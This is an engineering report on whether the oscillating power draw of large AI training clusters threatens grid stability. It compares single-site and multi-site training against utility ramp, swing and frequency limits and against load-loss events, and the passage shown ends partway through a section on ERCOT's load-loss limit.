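# Grid Stability and the Choice Between Single-Site and Multi-Site AI Training

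## Why a training run makes power demand swing, and what has to be decided

An AI training run fits a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to a large body of data. For the largest models, developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), coupled so tightly that they act as one machine. Such a cluster can draw a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The processors compute together, pause together to exchange results and then compute again, so the site's power demand rises and falls, often every few seconds. Because an electricity grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, engineers ask whether these swings limit the size of a cluster at one site, and whether a developer would do better to spread a single run over several sites. A site here means one campus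 with a common grid connection, or a group of adjacent campuses.

### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the cluster takes a new batch of examples and divides it among the GPUs. In the forward pass, each GPU runs its examples through the model to get predictions. It then measures the error of those predictions and, in the backward pass, works back through the model's layers to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which a small change to each parameter would alter the error. Because each GPU's gradient reflects only its own examples, an operation called all-reduce sums or averages the gradients across all GPUs and returns the result to each, so that every copy of the model makes the same update. In synchronous training, no GPU starts the next step until all have finished the current one and combined their results, so the slowest GPU sets the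 pace, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out.

Most of the power goes into the arithmetic. During both passes, the GPU's matrix-multiplication units run at or near full use, and the chip draws close to its thermal design power, the rated heat load its cooling must be able to remove. During the all-reduce, those units are mostly idle while data moves over the network, and the draw falls towards the idle level. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, attributes the fall to the end of the computing tasks, not the start of communication. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) reports that the draw of NVIDIA's H100 chip falls by 80% almost instantly. On its figures, a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

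Measured power does not switch between high and low as cleanly as this account suggests. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power draw of individual GPUs every tenth of a second during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. The forward pass appeared as a short interval of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one, because a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The main fine-tuning runs used four GPUs each, so they are good evidence for the shape of a training step but not for how a large site behaves.

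An ordinary data centre uses the same kinds of chips, which also switch between busy and idle, but its total power draw stays fairly smooth. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) attributes this to the tens of thousands of unrelated workloads sharing the building, whose rises and falls in demand cancel out. A large training job fills one or more buildings by itself, so there are no unrelated workloads to offset its swings.

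### Measurements from large clusters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) reported that power use across Meta's data centre could fluctuate instantly during training by amounts "on the order of tens of megawatts, stretching the limits of the power grid". The largest training configuration had 16,384 GPUs. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) put Meta's cluster at 24,000 H100s and 30 MW of computing equipment, so a change of tens of megawatts was most of what the cluster could draw. Jensen and colleagues' example implies a fall of 560 watts per chip, which would be only about 9 MW across 16,384 GPUs. Swings of tens of megawatts therefore fit the start or stop of a whole job better than the repeated swings within single training steps. Meta listed startup and shutdown among the causes, along with checkpoints and communication.

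In February 2025, Gan and Ranganathan of Google reported power fluctuations of tens of megawatts in clusters dedicated to synchronous training. The ramps were almost instantaneous and could recur every few seconds for weeks or months.

Choukse and colleagues have published the most detailed power waveform, measured during a full-scale training job on racks of H100 servers. Power draw dropped at intervals that range from a second or less to tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. GPUs account for more than half of the power provisioned for a server (the breakdown is for NVIDIA's newer GB200), so the other components draw too little steady power to hide the swing. The waveform's energy was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles lasting from five seconds down to a third of a second. Power grids have natural modes, frequencies at which they tend to oscillate when disturbed,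 in part of this band. Jensen and colleagues also found a slower swing in a test trace they built from the same waveform. Its largest dips were about 22 seconds apart, which produces a strong peak near 0.045 Hz, well below the band.

Power measured at a rack may also differ from power drawn from the grid, because transformers, power supplies and backup equipment lie between the two. Cheerla (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a review of 160 documents, found that almost all simulation studies of workload-driven oscillation use synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from computer telemetry. A rare grid-side record comes from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves the data centres of Northern Virginia. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, noticed power swings at a data-centre substation after a local line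 outage and at first took them for grid instability. A longer record showed that the load itself was cycling, at about 0.40 Hz by Cheerla's account, or once every two and a half seconds. Grid-side recorders measure only total power, so the link to a training job is an inference, but the period is consistent with the rack measurements.

Other pauses reduce power more or last longer than the one at the end of a step. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume after a fault. Computing largely stops during the save, and Wang and colleagues saw power fall to a plateau near the baseline of an active GPU without work. In clusters of hundreds of thousands of GPUs, network problems during an all-reduce can leave GPUs idle for up to a few seconds, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. A hardware failure can halt the entire job because the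 other chips cannot continue without the missing result. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or between eight and nine a day, and 419 of them were unexpected. *Large Loads* (2026), a report by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of power-system engineers, describes stops and restarts tens of times a day, each of which could remove 30–50% of the active load.

ESIG reports that such a drop takes microseconds, but that can be true only of the chips. According to the same report, a server's power supply keeps its input current steady for one or two mains cycles, which stretches the change at site level to as much as about 50 milliseconds. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts the ramps at job starts, checkpoints and faults at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. The end of a run causes the same kind of drop, which lasts if no other work is waiting. All these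 events are irregular, whereas a two-second training cycle repeats 43,200 times a day.

### How a grid absorbs a change in demand

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce what customers use at each instant. If demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its set value, which is 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe; if supply exceeds demand, it rises. Large deviations damage motors and electronics and trip protective switches. Operators restore the balance by raising or lowering the output of power stations, but these are large machines that respond slowly. A fast gas turbine can change its output by perhaps 10 to 20 MW per minute, according to Jensen and colleagues.

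Inertia slows changes in grid frequency, which gives power stations time to respond. Conventional generators contain heavy rotors that turn in step with the grid. When demand jumps, the missing energy first comes from the rotors' motion, and they slow down slightly; when demand drops, they speed up. Inertia does not restore the balance between supply and demand, which the stations' controls must do. Solar and wind plants connect through electronic converters and have no heavy rotor in step with the grid, and Ontiveros and colleagues point out that a grid with more of them has less inertia.

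The arrangement works well for households and shops, whose millions of small decisions add up to a smooth demand curve. Demand from a training job is neither smooth nor slow to change, and its regularity makes matters worse. A load that rises and falls near a natural frequency of the grid, or of a generator's shaft, can produce oscillations out of proportion to its size, much as well-timed pushes build up the motion of a playground swing. The US Department of Energy warns that some of the load oscillations from AI training may interfere with equipment at nearby power plants. In *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, Zhang and Rose (2026) of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, describe effects on synchronous machines, which are rotating generators, and report that these have occurred in the field.

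### The reference case

Developers seldom publish the power profile of a gigawatt site, so we compare the options using an assumed profile. The figures below are not measurements of any existing cluster.

| | 1 GW cluster | 5 GW successor |
|---|---|---|
| Draw while computing | 1,000 MW | 5,000 MW |
| Draw while synchronizing | 600 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Power swing, peak to trough | 400 MW | 2,000 MW |
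| Length of one cycle | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Frequency | 0.5 Hz | 0.5 Hz |

The cycle length is within the band that Choukse and colleagues measured and close to the Dominion record. The depth of the swing is less certain. ESIG puts the baseline of AI training sites at around 60–70% of peak demand, which would make the swing 300 to 400 MW, though it describes this baseline as a state of readiness, not the trough of a training step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a swing of 66.7 MW at the grid connection for 100,000 H100s behind a power chain of 90% efficiency. Ontiveros and colleagues' figures for Meta imply 1.25 kilowatts of equipment per GPU, so such a cluster would draw about 139 MW from the grid, and the swing would be 48% of that. Jensen and colleagues write that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second,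 but that range suits the accelerators better than a whole site, where cooling, networking and ordinary processors keep running. A swing of 40% is therefore a moderate assumption, and some sites could exceed it.

Size enters in the simplest possible way. If N chips pause together, each drops by Δp, and the power chain has efficiency η, the swing at the grid connection is

S = N × Δp / η.

With 100,000 chips, 600 watts and 0.9, this gives the 66.7 MW above. Choukse and colleagues also say that the swing grows in proportion to the number of GPUs and the peak power of each. Five times as many chips therefore produce five times the swing, provided that they all still pause at the same moment. ESIG cautions that the combined power profile of many racks can differ from that of a single rack. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the frequency of the swing depends on model size,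 batch size, how the work is divided among chips, the network and the hardware, so it can't be scaled from the number of chips in the same way. The two seconds used for the 5 GW successor are only meant to keep the two cases comparable.

Overlap of computing and communication works differently. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the cluster can begin to send these while it is still computing the others. This shortens the pause, but whatever pause remains may be just as deep. The gain appears in the frequency picture. For a rectangular wave of height S whose low phase takes up a fraction q of the cycle, the component at the basic frequency has an amplitude, measured from the mean, of

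A = (2S / π) × sin(πq).

In the 1 GW case, a pause that fills half the cycle produces a 255 MW component at 0.5 Hz, and a pause that fills a tenth produces 79 MW, although peak and trough are 400 MW apart in both cases. Good overlap, which shortens the pause, can therefore help a grid with a natural mode near 0.5 Hz without helping to meet a limit on the size of the swing. Complete overlap would remove the pause, but Choukse and colleagues report that most training of this type keeps a significant synchronization phase at the end of each step even with the known techniques.

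### Stability, supply and the choice to be made

Public debate about AI and electricity is mostly about supply, meaning whether there are enough power stations and lines to deliver 1,000 MW to a site continuously. Grid stability concerns how the site behaves once connected. According to an article in Utility Dive, debates over large loads address whether the system can connect and serve a data centre but leave out how the data centre behaves in operation. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, the Texas reliability body's summary of North American guidance, lists stability and resource adequacy as separate risks.

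Smoothing the swing takes far less energy than running the site. In the 1 GW case, if the pause fills half the cycle, a storage system that delivers 200 MW for one second and takes it back in the next would flatten demand completely, apart from losses. That is about 56 kilowatt-hours, while the site consumes some 19 million kilowatt-hours a day. Storage that small would not help a region that is short of generation, and a new power station would not remove the swing.

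The confusion matters because splitting a run across sites might solve both problems. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and the upper figure is about 5% of the country's generation. It mentions using spare power in different places as a reason to distribute training. Its best guess is still that single-site training stays the norm for two years, because the largest planned campus would hold about twice the computing capacity that the largest run needs. That argument covers only capacity. Even if a campus had all the power it needs under contract, its demand could still swing by more than its utility permits.

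In a news release on recent disturbances, ESIG distinguishes two stability problems. One is oscillation driven by the load itself. The other is failure of ride-through, in which a site disconnects from the grid during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. A 5 GW site with perfectly steady demand could still disconnect all at once.

A developer who wants the 5 GW run has three options. It can keep the run at one site and smooth the load there, for instance with batteries or with chips that hold a minimum draw during pauses, which requires extra equipment or wastes energy. It can split the run across sites, which requires long-distance fibre and perhaps an algorithm that lets the sites synchronize less often. Splitting helps the grid only if the sites' swings do not add up on the same network. Or it can use a smaller cluster and accept a longer run or a less capable model. How these options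 compare depends first on how much of the 400 or 2,000 MW swing must be removed before a grid operator will connect the site.

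## Checking repeated swings and ramps against what the grid tolerates

A utility can check a training cluster's expected load profile in three steps before connecting it. First, it compares the ramp rate, or how fast power draw changes, with what its power stations can follow. Second, it compares how much the draw varies within a few seconds with a permitted dynamic range. Third, it works out which frequencies the variation contains and whether the grid is sensitive to them. Choukse and colleagues describe utility specifications of this form, but the numbers differ widely and many utilities publish none.

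### Ramp rate and dynamic range

Ramp limits exist mainly to let generation keep up with demand. In *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections*, Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar (2025) compared the rules of seven US utilities and grid operators and found only one numerical ramp limit. Southern Company, which serves part of the US Southeast, allows 20 MW per minute in normal operation, about the ramp rate of a fast gas turbine. ERCOT in Texas holds each site to a commissioning plan based on a study of that site. The utility AEP asks the customer for a schedule of load steps and checks it against limits on voltage flicker.

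*Integrating Large Loads* (Rashwan, 2026) lists ramp limits from other grid operators. The American Transmission Company (ATC), in the upper Midwest, limits any change of more than 50 MW to less than 0.5 MW per second, or 30 MW per minute. Alberta's operator allows 10 MW per minute, Finland's at most 50, and Denmark's 60.

A planned start can stay within such limits. At Southern Company's rate, the 1 GW cluster would need 50 minutes to reach full power, and the 5 GW successor would need just over four hours. An unplanned stop is harder to keep within the limits because something other than the chips has to keep drawing power while the site ramps down.

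These limits are much stricter than grid frequency alone would require. Gupta and Kekatos (2026), in *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads*, simulated a simplified model of the western North American grid with about 61 GW of demand. When a 594 MW generator failed, frequency fell by 0.1 Hz and the generators oscillated against one another. When a 594 MW load ramped up over six seconds at the same place, frequency fell by only 0.025 Hz, without oscillation. That ramp was about 200 times as fast as ATC permits. The utilities' limits make more sense for protecting local voltage and the reserves that correct small imbalances from minute to minute. Rashwan notes that an operator could buy more of those reserves instead of tightening the ramp limit.

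A limit in megawatts per minute may miss the training cycle entirely. If the pause fills half of each two-second cycle, the 1 GW cluster averages 800 MW over any minute. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities compare scheduled with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, over which the swing also averages out.

The dynamic range, which is how much a site's power may vary, fills this gap. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that allows a job drawing 100 MW to vary by 10 MW. ATC's actual rule requires facilities above 200 MW to keep changes in power below 25 MW within any period shorter than five seconds. Alberta is far stricter about variation between 3 and 60 Hz, where it permits a total change of 160 kilowatts, less than the draw of one rack of recent NVIDIA servers. These limits are fixed amounts, so they stay the same even if a site grows fivefold.

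Dominion Energy instead limits the instantaneous voltage fluctuation at the connection point to 3%. The same swing in megawatts could therefore meet this limit where the network is strong and exceed it where the network is weak.

### Frequency content

For the third test, the utility breaks the load profile into components at different frequencies. Choukse and colleagues' example specification covers 0.1 to 20 Hz and caps the spectral magnitude at 20% of total harmonic energy. It isn't clear whether the cap applies to the whole band or to each frequency within it. A square wave with equal high and low phases fails either way, because 81% of its varying energy is at its fundamental frequency, and in the reference case about 99% is below 20 Hz. A percentage cap also doesn't account for the size of the load, so a 1 MW cluster with the same waveform would fail by the same margin.

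Southern Company's limits are easier to apply because they are in megawatts. According to Cheerla, the company caps a site's varying power at 10 MW between 0.1 and 5 Hz and at 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz, measured in slices 0.1 Hz wide. Fuller explains in *Emerging Performance Requirements* that the lower-band limit protects the natural modes of the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronous grid of eastern North America, and the upper-band limit protects generator shafts from twisting.

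At this scale, a developer can't comply by varying the length of the cycle to spread the energy over several slices. The 255 MW component of the 1 GW case carries as much power as about 650 components of 10 MW, and the lower band has only about 50 slices.

The frequency can also change after the site has passed its test. In the record Mishra and colleagues analysed at Dominion, one data centre cycled at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and never did so again. Its most common pattern was 0.2 Hz, and the 0.4 Hz cycle appeared nearly a year after the site first drew power. Each pattern lasted for days or longer. A utility therefore has to test the range of cycles that future jobs might produce, not just one sample trace.

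### How far a step moves grid frequency

Inertia determines the first effect of a sudden change in demand. Call the energy stored in the spinning generators E and the grid's normal frequency f0. If generation exceeds demand by ΔP, E grows at the rate ΔP. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1% rise in frequency means a 2% rise in energy:

dE/dt = (2E / f0) × df/dt.

Setting the left side equal to ΔP gives the initial rate of change of frequency:

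df/dt = ΔP × f0 / (2E).

ΔP is negative when demand jumps. The formula treats the whole grid as one rotor and holds only until the power stations' controls respond.

Engineers usually express the generators' stored energy, E, as H × S, where S is their combined rating and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds the stored energy could supply power at that rating. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 30 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, a unit of electrical rating close to a gigawatt) with H at 2, 4 and 6 seconds. That grid can represent the Texas grid when few conventional generators are running. The comparison below applies the same values of H to an isolated 1.5 GVA plant that supplies only the campus. Both cases use a 400 MW step on a 60 Hz system.

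| | H = 2 s | H = 4 s | H = 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-sized grid, 30 GVA | 0.20 Hz/s | 0.10 Hz/s | 0.07 Hz/s |
| Isolated plant, 1.5 GVA | 4.0 Hz/s | 2.0 Hz/s | 1.3 Hz/s |

Gupta and Kekatos put typical US limits for emergencies, such as the loss of a large generator, at 0.1 to 0.4 Hz per second for the rate of frequency change and 0.2 to 0.5 Hz for the total deviation. They argue for stricter limits on training loads, which are part of normal operation. The frequency change from one 400 MW step is near the bottom of the emergency range on the large grid but several times above the top on the isolated plant.

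Mughees and colleagues' simulation supports the formula. When a data centre cut its load by 1,976 MW on the 30 GVA grid with H at 4 seconds, frequency rose at 0.456 Hz per second over the first tenth of a second. The formula gives 0.494. The 5 GW successor's 2,000 MW swing is almost the same size as that load cut.

A repeated swing moves frequency less than a single step does, because the generators settle at the average demand. In the 1 GW case, each half-cycle leaves an imbalance of 200 MW for one second. With H at 4 seconds and no help from controls, frequency on the large grid would move up and down by 0.05 Hz in each cycle. On the isolated plant it would move by 1 Hz, reaching the outer emergency limit on both sides every two seconds. The 5 GW successor would move the large grid's frequency by 0.25 Hz.

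### Resonance

The estimate above assumes that all generators speed up and slow down together. In a real grid they also swing against one another, as if springs connected them, and these patterns of swinging are its natural modes. A periodic load that pushes on a mode causes a forced oscillation. How large it becomes depends on the distance between the two frequencies and on the damping ratio ζ, which measures how quickly the mode dies away by itself. For a single mode with natural frequency fn, a push at frequency f has an effect G times that of a constant push of the same strength:

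G = 1 / √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²], where r = f / fn.

At exact resonance r is 1, and G becomes 1 / (2ζ).

In a standard two-area test grid, Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, found a mode at 0.62 Hz with a damping ratio of 4.2%. For that mode G is 12 at resonance but only 2.7 at 0.5 Hz. A swing of about 91 MW at 0.62 Hz would therefore excite it as strongly as the reference cluster's 400 MW at 0.5 Hz. If the damping ratio were 0.5%, 11 MW at the natural frequency would be enough. (Choukse and colleagues call damping ratios well above one desirable, which makes sense only if they mean per cent, because a mode with a true ratio of one does not oscillate.)

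Resonance builds up quickly compared with the length of a training run. The mode in the two-area grid has a time constant of about six seconds, or three training cycles, while a run lasts for weeks.

Choukse and colleagues distinguish three frequency bands. In the lowest, below 1 Hz, whole regions swing against each other over the long lines that join them. The reference case has its strongest component in this band, at 0.5 Hz. According to Mughees and colleagues, modes that used to lie near 0.5 to 0.8 Hz are moving towards 0.1 to 0.3 Hz as solar and wind plants replace conventional generators, and their damping generally falls. A cycle that is safe at a site today may therefore become unsafe as the grid changes.

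Generators within one plant or in neighbouring plants swing against each other at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. A two-second cycle has a basic frequency of 0.5 Hz, but it reaches this band through its harmonics, the components at multiples of that frequency that give a square wave its sharp edges. In the 1 GW case, these harmonics are 85 MW at 1.5 Hz and 51 MW at 2.5 Hz.

Disturbances at about 7 Hz and above can twist generator shafts. A large steam turbine has several stages on one long shaft, and a disturbance at the right frequency makes them turn back and forth against each other, which can fatigue or break the metal. If each power change at the site takes 50 milliseconds, the reference cluster still produces about 13 MW at 7.5 Hz. Training can also cause fluctuations in this range directly. Krajacic and colleagues mention fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz within the computing phase.

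### What the simulations found

Two studies examined data centres that make up a large share of a region's load. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, used models of the western and northeastern North American grids. Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola (2025), in *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads*, used a test grid with 68 connection points, or buses. The table lists their results alongside two experiments by Krajacic and colleagues (2026), with swings measured from peak to trough.

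| Study | Grid model | Data-centre load | Frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Zhu | 179-bus western and 140-bus northeastern grids | Several shares of total load | Load cycle near 1 Hz, mode near 1.2 Hz | Grid frequency swings by up to about 0.5 Hz at the highest share |
| Kwon and colleagues | 68-bus grid, 16 generators | 35–37% of total load | Irregular fluctuations | Frequency collapses when fluctuations are 1.6 times as large |
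| Krajacic and colleagues | Four-bus grid with a weak connection | 150 MW | At the local mode | Stable with a 140 MW swing, unstable with 160 MW |
| Krajacic and colleagues | Five-area grid, 14 generators | Swing increased until failure | Mode at 0.57 Hz | Limit of 124, 322 or 434 MW at three sites in one area |

The four-bus experiment most clearly shows that the frequency of a load swing can matter more than its size. The mode was well damped, with a damping ratio of about 25%, and the grid would have recovered from any small disturbance. But a repeated 160 MW swing made its voltage collapse. When Krajacic and colleagues cut the generator's damping coefficient to a tenth of its original value, the limit fell to about 82 MW. When they then moved the load's frequency to 10% below the mode's, the same grid tolerated a swing of 149 MW, and at 10% above, it tolerated 273 MW.

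In their two-area grid, loads cycling at 0.2 Hz and 0.12 Hz still excited the mode near 0.6 Hz, through their third and fifth harmonics respectively, though less than a load at the mode's own frequency did. The frequency of strongest response also fell as the load grew, from 0.62 Hz for a 50 MW swing to 0.57 Hz for a 150 MW swing. A large load could therefore still cause resonance if the operator allows only a narrow margin around the calculated mode.

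The other two studies are weaker evidence about a single site. To match Kwon and colleagues' case, a cluster would have to draw more than a third of the system's load, which a 1 GW site would not do on any large North American grid. More usefully, they found that as average demand rose from 25% below its nominal value to 15% above, the damping ratio of a 0.40 Hz mode fell from about 1.15% to less than 0.5%, and the grid eventually became unstable. When the data centres were placed elsewhere, damping of a 0.64 Hz mode improved from 1.5% to nearly 16%, but a previously well-damped mode became unstable. So even a perfectly smooth load can change how sensitive a grid is to other disturbances.

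Ko and Zhu found that the share of data centres hardly affected damping. The difference from Kwon and colleagues' result may come from the converters they modelled at the data centres' connections. Ko and Zhu also report that unstable modes of the model grid reinforced the 0.5 Hz oscillation, so the load was not its only cause.

Gupta and Kekatos's results apply directly to the reference case. They calculated how much a load with a basic frequency of 0.5 Hz may vary without any generator exceeding 0.2 Hz of deviation or 0.2 Hz per second. At the most sensitive of four locations, and with their unit of 100 MW, the limit is about 361 MW at 0.5 Hz if there are no harmonics, and only 26 MW at 1.5 Hz even with no other component. The 1 GW cluster's 255 MW at the basic frequency is within the limit, but its 85 MW at 1.5 Hz is too high, so rounding off the edges of the square wave might be enough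 at that size. At 5 GW, the basic component alone is 1,273 MW, more than three times the limit. These limits are also generous. For ramps, the same study used 0.02 Hz per second, which would reduce the limit at 0.5 Hz to about 36 MW.

### Oscillations on real grids

In January 2019 a combined-cycle unit in Florida, a gas-fired plant that also runs a steam turbine on its waste heat, became unstable. According to Choukse and colleagues, the resulting oscillation grew quickly, levelled off and ended only when operators took the unit out of service. The source driving it was about 200 MW. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but Rashwan uses it to illustrate how a low-frequency source can excite oscillation modes between regions. The source was a generator rather than a load, but this makes little difference to the grid, because the effect depends on the size, location and frequency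 of the varying power. The 1 GW cluster's swing is twice as large, and its successor's is ten times as large. Whether either would spread as far depends on how close its frequency is to that of such a mode.

The best-documented oscillation from a data centre had a different cause, which its owner traced to the input stage of the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed converters between the grid and the servers. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center*, analysed several months of measurements from Dominion's grid. One night, lights flickered around three substations for nearly two hours. Mughees and colleagues report that four nearby hydroelectric units had just reduced their output, which weakened the local network. An existing oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz lost its damping and grew into a steady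 one at 14.7 to 14.8 Hz.

The converters' own controls interacted with a weak network and created a new oscillation mode, which did not require a training cycle. A developer who eliminated the training swing could still have the problem, and would have to fix it in the converters or strengthen the connection.

Dominion's record of the 0.4 Hz load cycle is more reassuring. The swings reached 10 to 15 MW at a data centre rated at 100 MW. Mishra and colleagues found no notable response in the nearest power station on the same network, a 700 MW plant with four gas turbines. The network had spread the variation over several transformers and lines, so little of it reached any one machine. This is good evidence that a small swing can be harmless even in the band of inter-regional modes, but it offers little evidence about a swing some thirty times as large.

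### What test grids leave open

Simulations on test grids show that a mechanism is possible and roughly what it depends on, but they cannot show how likely it is at a given site, because the outcome depends on damping, which the modeller chooses. Krajacic and colleagues, for example, set the stabilizing controls of the two-area grid so that its critical mode had a damping ratio below 5%. On a real grid, damping changes with the plants and lines in service. Gupta and Kekatos found that scaling all loads up or down by only 5% changed the permitted variation.

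Their models also leave out much of the equipment that could fail. Krajacic and colleagues exclude interactions faster than ordinary generator swings, so their limits do not show that turbine shafts are safe. Cheerla found no case in which a fixed model of a particular data centre had correctly predicted a measured disturbance that its makers had not used to build it. For 25 of the 33 combinations of model type and phenomenon that had any evidence, that evidence included no electrical measurements.

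A utility can narrow the uncertainty by measuring how its own grid responds. Gupta and Kekatos suggest estimating that response from everyday fluctuations, past disturbances or small deliberate test signals. Their method gives a separate limit for each location and frequency, which would suit a large training site better than one number for a whole service area. These limits would need updating as the grid changes.

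### The verdict on the reference case

Without smoothing, neither cluster would meet the published limits of ATC or Southern Company. The figures below assume that the pause fills half the cycle and that each change in power takes 50 milliseconds.

| Test | Limit | 1 GW cluster | 5 GW successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change within 5 seconds (ATC) | 25 MW | 400 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Component at 0.5 Hz (Southern Company) | 10 MW | 255 MW | 1,273 MW |
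| Component at 5.5 Hz (Southern Company) | 2.5 MW | 20 MW | 102 MW |

To satisfy ATC, the developer would have to remove 94% of the swing at 1 GW and 99% at 5 GW. Southern Company's 10 MW cap allows a square-wave swing of about 16 MW, so the developer would have to remove 96% at 1 GW and 99% at 5 GW.

Where no numerical limit exists, the utility decides from its own study whether the swings are acceptable. A 1 GW cluster on a strong part of a large grid, with no poorly damped mode near 0.5 Hz or its main harmonics, could probably run without smoothing and not destabilize the grid. A cautious utility could still reasonably refuse, because the cycle can change with the next job and the closest measured precedent is a 10 to 15 MW swing. The same cluster on an isolated 1.5 GW plant would be unacceptable at any cycle length near two seconds.

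The 5 GW successor is a much clearer case. Its 2,000 MW swing is more than four times the largest swing that any site in the five-area simulation withstood, and no utility should be expected to accept it. But these tests limit the swing, not the average draw, so a 5 GW site that kept its variation within the limits would pass with the same few megawatts to spare as a site one-fifth its size.

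## Checking the sudden loss of a whole site

A site can disturb the grid not only through its power swings but also by suddenly ceasing to draw power. A short circuit elsewhere on the transmission network usually triggers such a load loss. ERCOT has calculated how much demand the Texas grid can lose at once, and its figure is the closest thing to a numerical limit on the size of a site.

### How a distant fault disconnects a data centre

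Lightning, a fallen branch or a failed component can cause a short circuit, or fault, on a high-voltage line. Current rushes towards the fault, and voltage sags over a wide area, most deeply near the fault. Relays open the circuit breakers at the ends of the line. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) gives the normal time for this as four to seven cycles of the alternating current, or about 70 to 120 milliseconds. Voltage then recovers, and most motors and appliances keep running.

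Data centres are more sensitive because their owners install equipment to shield the servers from any disturbance. When the incoming voltage leaves a preset range, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) stops drawing from the grid and runs the servers on batteries. UPS settings are often based on the ITIC curve, a computer-industry guideline under which equipment need only survive a deep voltage sag for 20 milliseconds, and an ordinary fault lasts several times as long.

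The settings also determine when and how a system returns to the grid. Some return as soon as the voltage recovers, and others wait. Some count disturbances and, after a certain number in a short time, transfer the building to diesel generators until staff reconnect it by hand.

The servers keep running throughout, so from the owner's point of view the equipment has worked as intended. But the power stations are still producing what the site was using a moment earlier, so grid frequency rises until they cut their output. Local voltage tends to rise too, because the lines are carrying less current. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) warns that these swings can make more equipment disconnect.

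The load lost in one fault is

L = Σ Dᵢ × uᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the power that site i draws and uᵢ is the share of it that the site's protection disconnects. The training algorithm is not in the formula. A cluster that synchronizes every two seconds and one that synchronizes once an hour lose the same load if their protection has the same settings. The training cycle only affects how much the site is drawing at the moment of the fault.

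Synchronous training can indirectly increase the demand lost in a voltage sag. If the sag resets only some of the servers in a synchronous job, the others soon stop too, as they do after a hardware failure. The site's demand then falls further, even though most of its power equipment stayed connected.

### The two events in Northern Virginia

In July 2024 a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the grid, reported in a January 2025 review that automatic switches had repeatedly re-energized the damaged line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Some data centres had uninterruptible power supplies set to allow only three disturbances within a minute, so they moved to backup power and stayed there until staff reconnected them.

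The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. In *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 affected load points, all data centres, at 25 to 30 substations. Each load point lost between 2 and 85 MW, but together they lost as much as a 1.5 GW campus would draw. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, and voltage stayed below 110% of its nominal value.

According to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*, a fault on another 230-kilovolt line on 22 July 2026 led "numerous data centers" in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power, which removed roughly 3,000 MW of load, twice as much as in 2024. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that this took seconds. (PJM operates the grid in Virginia and in all or part of a dozen other states.) Texas RE describes a rapid frequency spike across the whole Eastern Interconnection. Existing controls brought conditions back to normal, but more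 slowly than usual. If the frequency rise was proportional to the lost load, as scaled from the 2024 event, frequency would have peaked near 60.09 Hz, though the grid's inertia and reserves vary from day to day.

Most of the Texas ride-through failures since 2023 listed in a conference presentation published by NERC (2026) involved cryptocurrency mines. Three involved a single industrial load with electronic motor drives, one involved oil and gas sites together with crypto mines, and the rest involved crypto mines alone. By mid-2025, the largest loss from electronic loads was 432 MW, at sites that had been drawing about 800 MW.

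ERCOT attributes the modest size to luck in where the faults occurred. It simulated a three-phase fault at a critical point on the 345-kilovolt network, with the electronic loads in West Texas drawing their full approved 3,055 MW. Between 1,500 and 2,500 MW disconnected, depending on the assumed trip settings.

These events are good evidence for the mechanism, because AI sites use the same kinds of power supplies and backup systems. They don't show how a gigawatt training site would behave, since its owner could choose different equipment.

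### How ERCOT arrived at 3,200 MW

Grid operators have long kept reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station. If demand suddenly drops, they need stations that can quickly reduce their output, but many already run near their minimum when demand is low.

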